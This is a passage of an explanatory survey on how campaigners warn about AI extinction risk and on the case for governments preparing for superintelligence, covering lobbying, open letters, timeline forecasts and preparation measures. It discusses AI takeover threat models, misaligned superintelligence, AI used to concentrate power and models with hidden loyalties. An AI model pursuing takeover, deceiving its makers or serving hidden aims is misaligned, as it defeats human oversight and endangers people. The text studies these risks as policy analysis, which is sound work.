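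A dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how little such cases can settle. Soares describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He had advised the drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to ask for strict, enforceable rules. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology companies, so they evidently didn't think it was about survival. He also thinks people become suspicious when someone who fears the end of the world asks only for annual reports. He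 concedes that he and his friend each read the evidence as support for what they already believed.

Soares finds better evidence in the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly, which is a good rate for a book with such a title. But praising a book is a much smaller commitment than backing a treaty, and most of the AI professionals they approached were as reluctant to comment as the politicians.

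ControlAI has tried plain speech on many more people. In September 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to support a statement with the word "extinction" in its first sentence. Staffers and MPs who saw the text early on said nobody would sign it. García Martínez (2025), who led the briefings, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed by May 2025. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After forty or fifty, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the campaign spread more easily. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 125 in July, still under a tenth of the people who sit in Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

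The statement is milder than this history suggests. It reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Supporters don't have to predict extinction or call for a ban. García Martínez recommends this indirect approach because if she herself claims that AI could wipe out humanity, she has to prove it on the spot, but if she shows a lawmaker a list of famous people who are worried, the lawmaker wants to know why. The campaign therefore shows that politicians will sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, which is less than MIRI needs from them. Several MPs went further in December 2025 by calling for a prohibition, and Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence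 that ControlAI drafted, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

In a follow-up post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises against changing the message to suit a lawmaker's party, because lawmakers will notice the inconsistency and an advocate who hides the problem from someone gives up the chance to convince them of it. She also learned to bring a next step to every meeting, after one parliamentarian interrupted to say they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

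PauseAI wants to warn voters too, because it thinks politicians who believe the warning still won't act without voters' backing. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes compare her situation to choosing a restaurant for a date. If a packed restaurant disappoints, the crowd shares the blame, but whoever picks an empty one takes all of it, even if the choice was sensible. They want voters to organise visibly so that politicians don't have to take that risk alone. They ask for a pause under an international treaty because they think a movement needs one simple demand, and they keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they find inflammatory and occasionally violent.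 PauseAI is still small. Its biggest protest, which it describes as the largest on AI safety up to that point, drew 300 people in London, and the group had run on less than $600,000 since 2023.

### The case for starting with harms people already feel

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that telling people so has failed to move them. Three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low. But in August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT, and searches for "AI regulation" rose as well. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to three psychological barriers.

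According to terror management theory, people reminded of death cling to their existing beliefs and self-image, so they play down or reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to attract attention and then trigger this defence. They suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it. However, the theory is less well supported than they suggest. In 2022, a multi-laboratory project called Many Labs 4 failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results.

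People also have a poor feel for exponential growth. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it can complete 512-hour tasks. Someone who saw the first doubling and expects another hour every four months would predict 10 hours. To that person, a scenario such as *AI 2027* is easy to dismiss as unrealistic.

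Finally, people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives. Parents can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Films depict takeovers, but they also lead audiences to associate them with killer robots and heroes.

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for this argument because it influenced opinion and policy although no viewer had lived through a full nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that everyone had seen the pictures of Hiroshima and many millions remembered bombed cities. If they are right, extinction warnings may become easier to take in as AI incidents accumulate. The Hugging Face attack was an early example, but it damaged a company, and few people outside the industry felt any effect.

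Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend starting with jobs and with children and relationships, which also did well in their test of messages. From a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, they identified two groups as the easiest to mobilise. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated professionals who use AI heavily and fear that it will soon do their work. "World Guardians" are somewhat older, fairly affluent and socially progressive, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. Both groups vote and take part in civic life more than most people.

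The plan then depends on what Trippenbach and colleagues call spillover. Anger over suicides could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air pollution, wildlife loss and energy supply eventually became one political issue, "the environment". But a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without addressing the larger danger. They therefore want campaigners to present every harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules.

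The evidence is weaker than the confident recommendation suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has directly tested whether these psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Searches measure curiosity about the news, and people who fear superintelligence may search for something other than "AI extinction". The lack of a movement may also have a simpler explanation, which is that hardly anyone had funded one, and PauseAI's entire budget over three years would buy little television advertising.

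Campaigners' experience gives some support to each view. A PauseAI organiser who once hoped to recruit people through other complaints got a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright did little better, and the organiser now thinks every message should lead with extinction. But García Martínez credits sexualised deepfakes with making some British parliamentarians doubt existing law and want to know more. Though unrelated to superintelligence, the deepfakes helped make parliamentarians more receptive to ControlAI's message about extinction.

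### The case for quiet persuasion

For years, many people who worried about superintelligence saw no need to reach a mass audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, brought researchers and company staff together in Puerto Rico without journalists. In an open letter that month, the institute asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and didn't mention extinction. Thousands of researchers signed the letter, which they could do without accusing their own field of endangering humanity.

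Scott Alexander defends a version of this approach on Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and isn't sure what would help most. For now, he would press companies to be honest about their systems, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and fund research on how AI systems form goals. He expects that once AI is closer to dangerous, the threat will be easier to understand and more of the public will support action. Until then, he argues, advocates need officials, academics and executives to keep talking to them, and those people prefer advocates who are calm. Alexander notes that the moderates and MIRI both say only what they believe, and that both also happen to think their own message is better public relations.

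There is some historical support for the moderates' view. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed to earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong popular movement behind them. They think AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain from continuing. They also take seriously the fear that a mass movement could drift, polarise or turn against technology in general, which is partly why they gave their organisation a code of conduct and the power to expel chapters.

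The main weakness of quiet persuasion is that the companies can do it too. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues argue more generally that when voters don't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide it. Waiting makes sense only if the danger becomes apparent in time, and MIRI doesn't expect a warning clear enough to make action easy.

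### Public warnings from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute had turned to the public by March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so it doesn't fully match either strategy. No major laboratory paused. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and said so in *TIME* under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

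Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, signed it with Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was as blunt about the danger as MIRI could want, but it contained no policy, so people who would have disagreed about a pause could all support it. García Martínez shows lawmakers this list of signatories.

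The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, along with people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

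Employees of the companies building the most advanced AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, called it the most important open letter in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

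News reports differed on what the employees wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they wanted help building the tools to slow it down if that ever became necessary. The letter's wording, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), supports Nolan's account. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is close to the off-switch that MIRI had described two years earlier as its less dramatic request.

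In September the warnings from inside the companies became blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned because he thought AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Resignations and forgone money make a forecast harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, though they don't prove it right.

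On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". The two larger steps still depend on competitors and governments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown.

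Company heads signed the warnings of May 2023 and July 2026, which left development free to continue, but mostly did not sign demands to stop it. Musk signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company the same month. Advocates of quiet persuasion can argue that modest requests got the people who run the laboratories to sign. MIRI can reply that it took three years to get from calling extinction risk a priority to asking for tools that might one day allow a slowdown.

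### Where the strategies disagree about facts

Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most people will turn away from a message about extinction, while Soares predicts that they will respect someone who says it without hesitation. Experiments that compare average reactions may measure the wrong thing. If a message repelled most people but made one American adult in a thousand willing to act, that would still be more than 250,000 people, and PauseAI would welcome even a fraction of them.

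It is unclear whether concern about jobs or chatbots leads to concern about superintelligence. The artists' indifference to PauseAI suggests that it doesn't, at least when strangers ask, but the British lawmakers who came to the issue through deepfakes show that it sometimes may. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over months. They would also need to check whether laws passed because of present harms give regulators any power over the most capable systems.

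The camps also explain politicians' behavior differently. PauseAI thinks that convinced legislators stay silent because too few voters care. ControlAI thinks that most legislators have never heard the argument from someone they trust, and the moderates think that legislators listen to experts and companies who can work with them. Each explanation could be true of some legislators. García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the legislators she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, which fits ControlAI's explanation best.

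Other disagreements are about AI itself. Building a coalition around jobs and then widening it could take a decade, which is too slow if superintelligence is three years away. If MIRI is right that only a worldwide halt can prevent catastrophe, audits and safety tests won't be enough, even if a campaign about children secures them all. But if such measures would remove most of the risk, a campaign that holds out for a halt and gets nothing could do great harm.

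## The argument for preparing before superintelligence exists

Campaigners who disagree about how to warn people mostly agree that governments should do something before superintelligence exists. Nobody has to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster to think so. The general argument runs like this:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Institutions adapt slowly.
3. People will make some early decisions that nobody can reverse.
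4. Later AI cannot make all of those decisions for us.
5. Societies must therefore begin to prepare before they are certain of the risk.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If parliaments could react within days, they could wait and see. If every mistake allowed a second attempt, people could learn as they did with cars, which killed a great many passengers before governments required seat belts. If some future AI could make the hard decisions better than we can, it would make sense to leave those decisions to the AI. The first premise is easier to satisfy than it seems, because "may" requires only a serious chance.

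*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a long essay from the research group Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. William MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He and Fin Moorhouse take the risk of an AI takeover seriously, but think people who worry about it have neglected almost everything else that would happen at the same time.

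### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, whereas on their figures from early 2025, the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs fell tenfold and the available computing power grew 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

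Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate one another's work. Given these limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, because AI can't speed up every laboratory experiment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, which comes to nearly ten million-fold in a decade. That growth would exceed the requirement even if the estimate were several hundred times too high.

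The argument is weakest in how it defines "a century of progress". MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to worries about slow experiments by saying that the overall pace is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for no progress in medicine. But a decade with several centuries of progress in mathematics and ten ordinary years of progress in medicine and engineering would strain governments much less than the decade they ask readers to picture. New weapons and factories require physical work, and the pace of that work is much harder to estimate.

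*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the narrower question of how much AI could speed up AI research through better software alone. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Axios covered the paper on 28 September under a headline quoting its warning, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026).

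Their calculation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly an attempt to measure what Bostrom called recalcitrance. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same speed if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is higher. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. They found mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress, and no direct evidence on the effect of training runs, which can take three months or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse had put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

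### What a faster pace does to decisions

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis lasted thirteen days, but at ten times the pace it would have lasted about 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that President Kennedy would then have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believed that war had started, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

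The danger in this example comes from technology speeding up while human thought does not. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, nobody would notice any difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second scenario, in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The missile crisis also wouldn't shrink to 31 hours just because laboratories worked faster, since ships would still need days to cross the Atlantic. The 31-hour figure fits a fight between computer programs better than a naval blockade.

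Technology can change substantially in the time slow institutions take to act. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months to go from a proposal in April 2021 to a law in force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to rework the text to cover models of that kind. If technology advanced ten times faster, those 40 months would contain 33 years of change at the ordinary pace, and a law that took as long would be roughly a generation out of date when it took effect.

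### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it would significantly affect the value of present and future life. An AI takeover is one, but most of the others would be dangerous even if AI did exactly what its owners asked.

Some are weapons. By their estimate, one large aircraft hangar could hold enough insect-sized armed drones to attack every person on Earth. They also worry about engineered viruses. Chan and colleagues explain why faster science may not help attackers and defenders equally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person.

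Other risks concern power. Every dictator so far has relied on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. An army of obedient machines would remove that limit, and the ruler could copy the same loyalty into new machines for as long as someone maintained them. People could also hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals were doing so, even if nobody wanted the result.

The essay also raises stranger problems. If some AI systems turn out to have experiences that matter morally, lawmakers will have to decide what people owe them, and giving each copy a vote would hand most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest. Countries will have to agree on who may use the solar system's resources before one country takes a lead that the others can't close. AI could flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods, or make people so suspicious that they ignore good advice.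 MacAskill and Moorhouse also count missing the benefits as a failure, because they think AI could make everyone very rich but that a few people might keep nearly all the gains. They expect their list of problems to be incomplete.

Readers who find asteroid mining hard to take seriously can leave it out without weakening the argument much. Considering a range of challenges matters mainly because addressing one can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI work into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give extraordinary power to whoever ran the project. Someone who prepares only for an AI takeover might choose the merger without noticing the danger of concentrating power.

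### Decisions that later AI could not make for us

One argument against most preparation is that only alignment is worth working on beforehand. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with ours, would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than we could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for more capable AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, years of searching for drugs by hand won't add much. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later. But other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A politician or company head who already has money, staff and legal authority could seize control of a country with the help of AI too weak to do so on its own. That person would then control the later, wiser AI that ought to restrain them.

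Good advice also takes time to turn into action. Presidents serve fixed terms, and governments can take years to negotiate a treaty even when everyone knows what it should contain. Rules on procurement or secrecy may prevent officials from using good AI advice even when it is available. Officials may also prefer a system that tells them what they want to hear, just as they often choose human advisers for loyalty.

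The most interesting reason concerns bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Imagine two rival countries, one with an 80% chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources and the other with a 20% chance. They could agree in advance to split everything 80–20. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of a share grows with its square root, so that the first slice is worth more than the last:

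| | Value of gambling | Value of the agreed split |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger country | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Weaker country | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both sides should sign an agreement to share while neither knows which will win. Once one has won, it has everything and no reason to share, and no AI, however capable, can restore the earlier uncertainty. But the winner might break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope that AI could help. Part of the solution would then depend on future AI, although they said it couldn't wait.

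### Arrival forecasts in 2026

Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive have changed several times, even within one group of forecasters. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for the Japanese technology press, that the new model's central estimates were May 2031 for AI that can write software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. The dates moved later partly because the new model included limits on electricity, data centres and chips. Isshiki had thought the original 2027 date close to fortune-telling and recommended treating the new dates as material for a thought experiment.

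In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved back towards the present, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that little had changed.

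On 10 November the group announced a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work better than top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Such AI would be close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

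Three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says he thinks some people are overreacting. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

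These people all worked on AI risk before they made these forecasts, so the range leaves out most sceptics. Still, careful forecasters who follow the subject full-time shifted their expected dates by years within months, first later and then earlier. These shifts are a reason to distrust any single date, and they make a plan that works for only one date look reckless. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

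### Two tests of whether to prepare now

The first test concerns timing. Waiting for a warning works only if

*time from warning to event > time to notice + time to decide + time to prepare*

Suppose governments wait for a warning before they prepare, and the warning is AI taking over all AI research. Suppose also that superintelligence follows 18 months later, about as long as Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration might take. If governments need six months to notice and decide, and three years to set up a treaty with trained inspectors, they would need 42 months in total, and the treaty would be ready two years after superintelligence arrived. All these figures are illustrative.

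But if governments prepare in advance, they can leave the costly final step, putting the treaty into effect, until the warning comes. Suppose drafting, research and training take 30 of the 36 months. With that work done, governments need only six months to notice and decide and six to put the treaty into effect, a total of 12 months out of the 18 available. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and recommend that governments build them early and activate them as evidence comes in.

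The test also depends on someone recognising the warning. If each new AI model is only a little better than the last, there may be no day on which everybody agrees that something has changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing half of machine learning researchers' work. The nearest published figure is from Anthropic. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the company reported that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. This isn't quite the same measure, and Anthropic calculates it itself, but at that pace a trigger of 50% might not give much notice.

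The second test concerns cost. Preparing now pays if

*probability of the event × share of the loss averted × loss > cost*

The event here is a catastrophe, so its probability is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance that it leads to disaster. For illustration, take a 10% chance of disaster if it arrives, a loss of $100 trillion (very roughly a year of the world's output), and a programme that costs $20 billion and averts 1% of the loss. The arrival chance then decides the matter:

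| Chance of arrival | Expected benefit | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (top of the AI Futures range for 2027) | $65 billion | Yes |
| 35% (bottom of that range) | $35 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $20 billion | Breaks even |
| 5% (a sceptic's figure, invented here) | $5 billion | No |

A year's output is a low estimate of the loss from extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at only $1 million each would make the loss 80 times as large, and the programme would break even if superintelligence had a 0.25% chance of arriving. This should make people suspicious of the test, because almost any project would pass it if it were said to reduce the risk of extinction. The argument then has to be about the share of the loss averted, which is the number people know least about. However likely superintelligence is, the programme would have no value if it averted none of the loss.

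The two tests also affect each other. An earlier arrival makes the event more likely within the next few years but leaves less time to avert it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year, when only the quickest measures are ready and the programme averts 0.2% of the loss. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit is $10 billion, half the cost. If the 50% chance is instead spread over eight years, and the extra time lets the programme avert 2%, the benefit is $100 billion. Slow preparations are therefore worth most if superintelligence is some years away. If it is coming next year, delaying it becomes more valuable than anything that needs years to build. Lifland and colleagues accordingly responded to their new forecast by calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

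MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. The comparison shows why preparation should start early, but not how much to spend on it. Insurers can price a policy because they know roughly how often houses burn down, and the policy pays out even if the owner did nothing to prevent the fire. There are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk, and preparation helps only if it works. MacAskill and Moorhouse's better argument is that society would lose little by doing much of what they propose, even if the intelligence explosion never happens.

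### Objections

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks most preparation neglects the main risk, human extinction. In January 2026, a research project on resilience in the age of AI asked experts how people could cope with the changes ahead, and Krueger (2026) replied that the questions presupposed humanity's survival. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless" if it happens. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because other measures might reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

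Krueger is right that nobody can recover from extinction, so plans for job losses or better hospitals can't replace prevention. But an international ban also requires preparation. Countries would need ways to check that others were complying, and would have to reach agreement before the technology advanced too far. Krueger also says that extinction isn't guaranteed. If its chance were 60% (his essay gives no figure), preparations that help only survivors would still have 40% of the value they would have if survival were certain. His objection is therefore a strong argument for giving prevention priority, and it is strongest against programmes that leave work on a ban to others.

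Preparation might also make building superintelligence look acceptable. During the Cold War, some opponents of fallout shelters argued that teaching people to survive a nuclear war made such a war more thinkable. A government with an AI emergency plan could similarly tell voters that the risk is under control, and companies could cite the plan when people demand a halt. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions lends some support to this worry. Besides slowing the intelligence explosion with regulation, they suggest that starting it earlier could spread it over a longer period and keep the fastest changes more manageable. People who want nobody to start it are unlikely to see an earlier start as preparation.

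Supporters can answer that many of the same tools would also help with a halt. Chan and colleagues include ways to pace AI research and verify agreements in their version of preparation, and a government that wanted to stop development would need both. This argument works for inspectors and shutdown procedures, but much less well for measures premised on superintelligence arriving on time, with only the details undecided. A campaigner could reasonably support the first kind and oppose the second. A survey experiment could test whether an emergency plan weakens public support for a ban.

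Another objection is that we can't prepare for something we can't describe. This is partly right, as MacAskill and Moorhouse concede. A committee in 1925 that tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed most of what happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that would improve decisions across many possible futures, such as getting governments to respond faster. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They could have set it up years earlier, because nobody needed to predict the crisis to see that two nuclear powers should be able to talk quickly.

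This answers the objection for crises in which people are still making the decisions. It doesn't help much if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would win by means nobody had thought of, since a government that responded faster would still lose. Another drawback of general measures is that officials can call almost anything "resilience", and nobody can show that it failed until the crisis comes.

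The last objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere. The second test compared the programme's benefit with its cost, but a sensible donor would also compare it with the best alternative. Charity researchers have estimated that mosquito nets and similar programmes can save a life for very roughly $5,000, so $20 billion would save four million people. On the illustrative figures above, the preparation programme would save 2.8 million lives in expectation if the chance of arrival is 35%, and 5.2 million if it is 65%. These results are close enough that a small change in any guess would reverse their order, and we know far more about the nets.

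In practice, the cost of saving each life would rise if any charity spent $20 billion on nets. When hardly anyone has worked on a problem, the first few million dollars of preparation may also achieve much more per dollar than the average. Some spending serves both purposes. Faster vaccine production, for example, also helps against natural epidemics. The cheapest preparations, such as drafting emergency powers or working out how to verify a treaty, mainly use the time of officials and researchers. These replies support a modest programme better than a vast one. They also address concerns about money better than concerns about time, since a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hospitals.

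## What preparation would consist of and how far it has got

Broad preparation would involve hospital engineers, vaccine makers, unemployment offices and courts, as well as ministers and their staff, because advanced AI could do harm in several unrelated ways. The list below gives the main measures and a rough guess at how long each would take.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who would act | Time needed | Useful without superintelligence? |
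|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for a serious AI incident | Nobody knows who may shut a system down or whom to call | Governments, AI companies, operators of power, water and banking | Months to write and rehearse | Yes, for ordinary cyberattacks and outages |
| Defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attack | Attackers improve faster than defenders | Software makers, hospitals, health agencies, DNA suppliers | Days for a software fix, years for old equipment or a vaccine factory | Yes, against criminals and natural epidemics |
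| Income, work and education policy | People lose wages faster than they find other work | Legislatures, finance ministries, schools | Weeks for payments if the system exists, years for retraining | Partly; it depends on how many jobs weaker AI replaces |
| Protection against concentrated power | A few people use obedient AI to escape elections, courts or their own staff | Legislatures, courts, armed forces, company boards | Years | Yes, against ordinary abuses of power |
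| Channels between rival states | One state mistakes another's AI accident for an attack | Foreign and defence ministries, technical agencies | Weeks to install, years to build trust | Yes, in other crises |
| Public information | People don't know what to do or whom to believe | Emergency agencies, schools, broadcasters | Weeks for a leaflet, years for trust | Yes |

Nearly all of this preparation would be useful even without superintelligence, so politicians can defend it to voters who think the idea is science fiction. But that also means most of it isn't aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors trained to check that no country is secretly building such a system would matter far more if the danger is real, but would have little to do otherwise.

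Income policy shows that useful preparation can be mundane. On 27 March 2020 the United States passed a law that sent most adults up to $1,200, and the first payments arrived about two weeks later because the tax authority already had people's bank details. State unemployment offices did worse. New Jersey's governor had to appeal for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still ran on it. A government could replace such systems now without taking a view on superintelligence. It would be much harder to decide who should own the machines if most people no longer lived on wages.

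In biology, the quickest step is for companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which many of the large ones have done voluntarily since 2009. Cleaning indoor air and building spare vaccine factories would take years.

Protection against concentrated power is probably the hardest to arrange, because the people who would have to accept limits already hold the power. Legislators could require more than one institution to approve military uses of AI, let outside auditors check models for hidden loyalty to their makers, and protect employees who report abuse. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent on an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Such a rule might stop software from starting a war by mistake, but it wouldn't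 stop a leader from misusing an obedient army.

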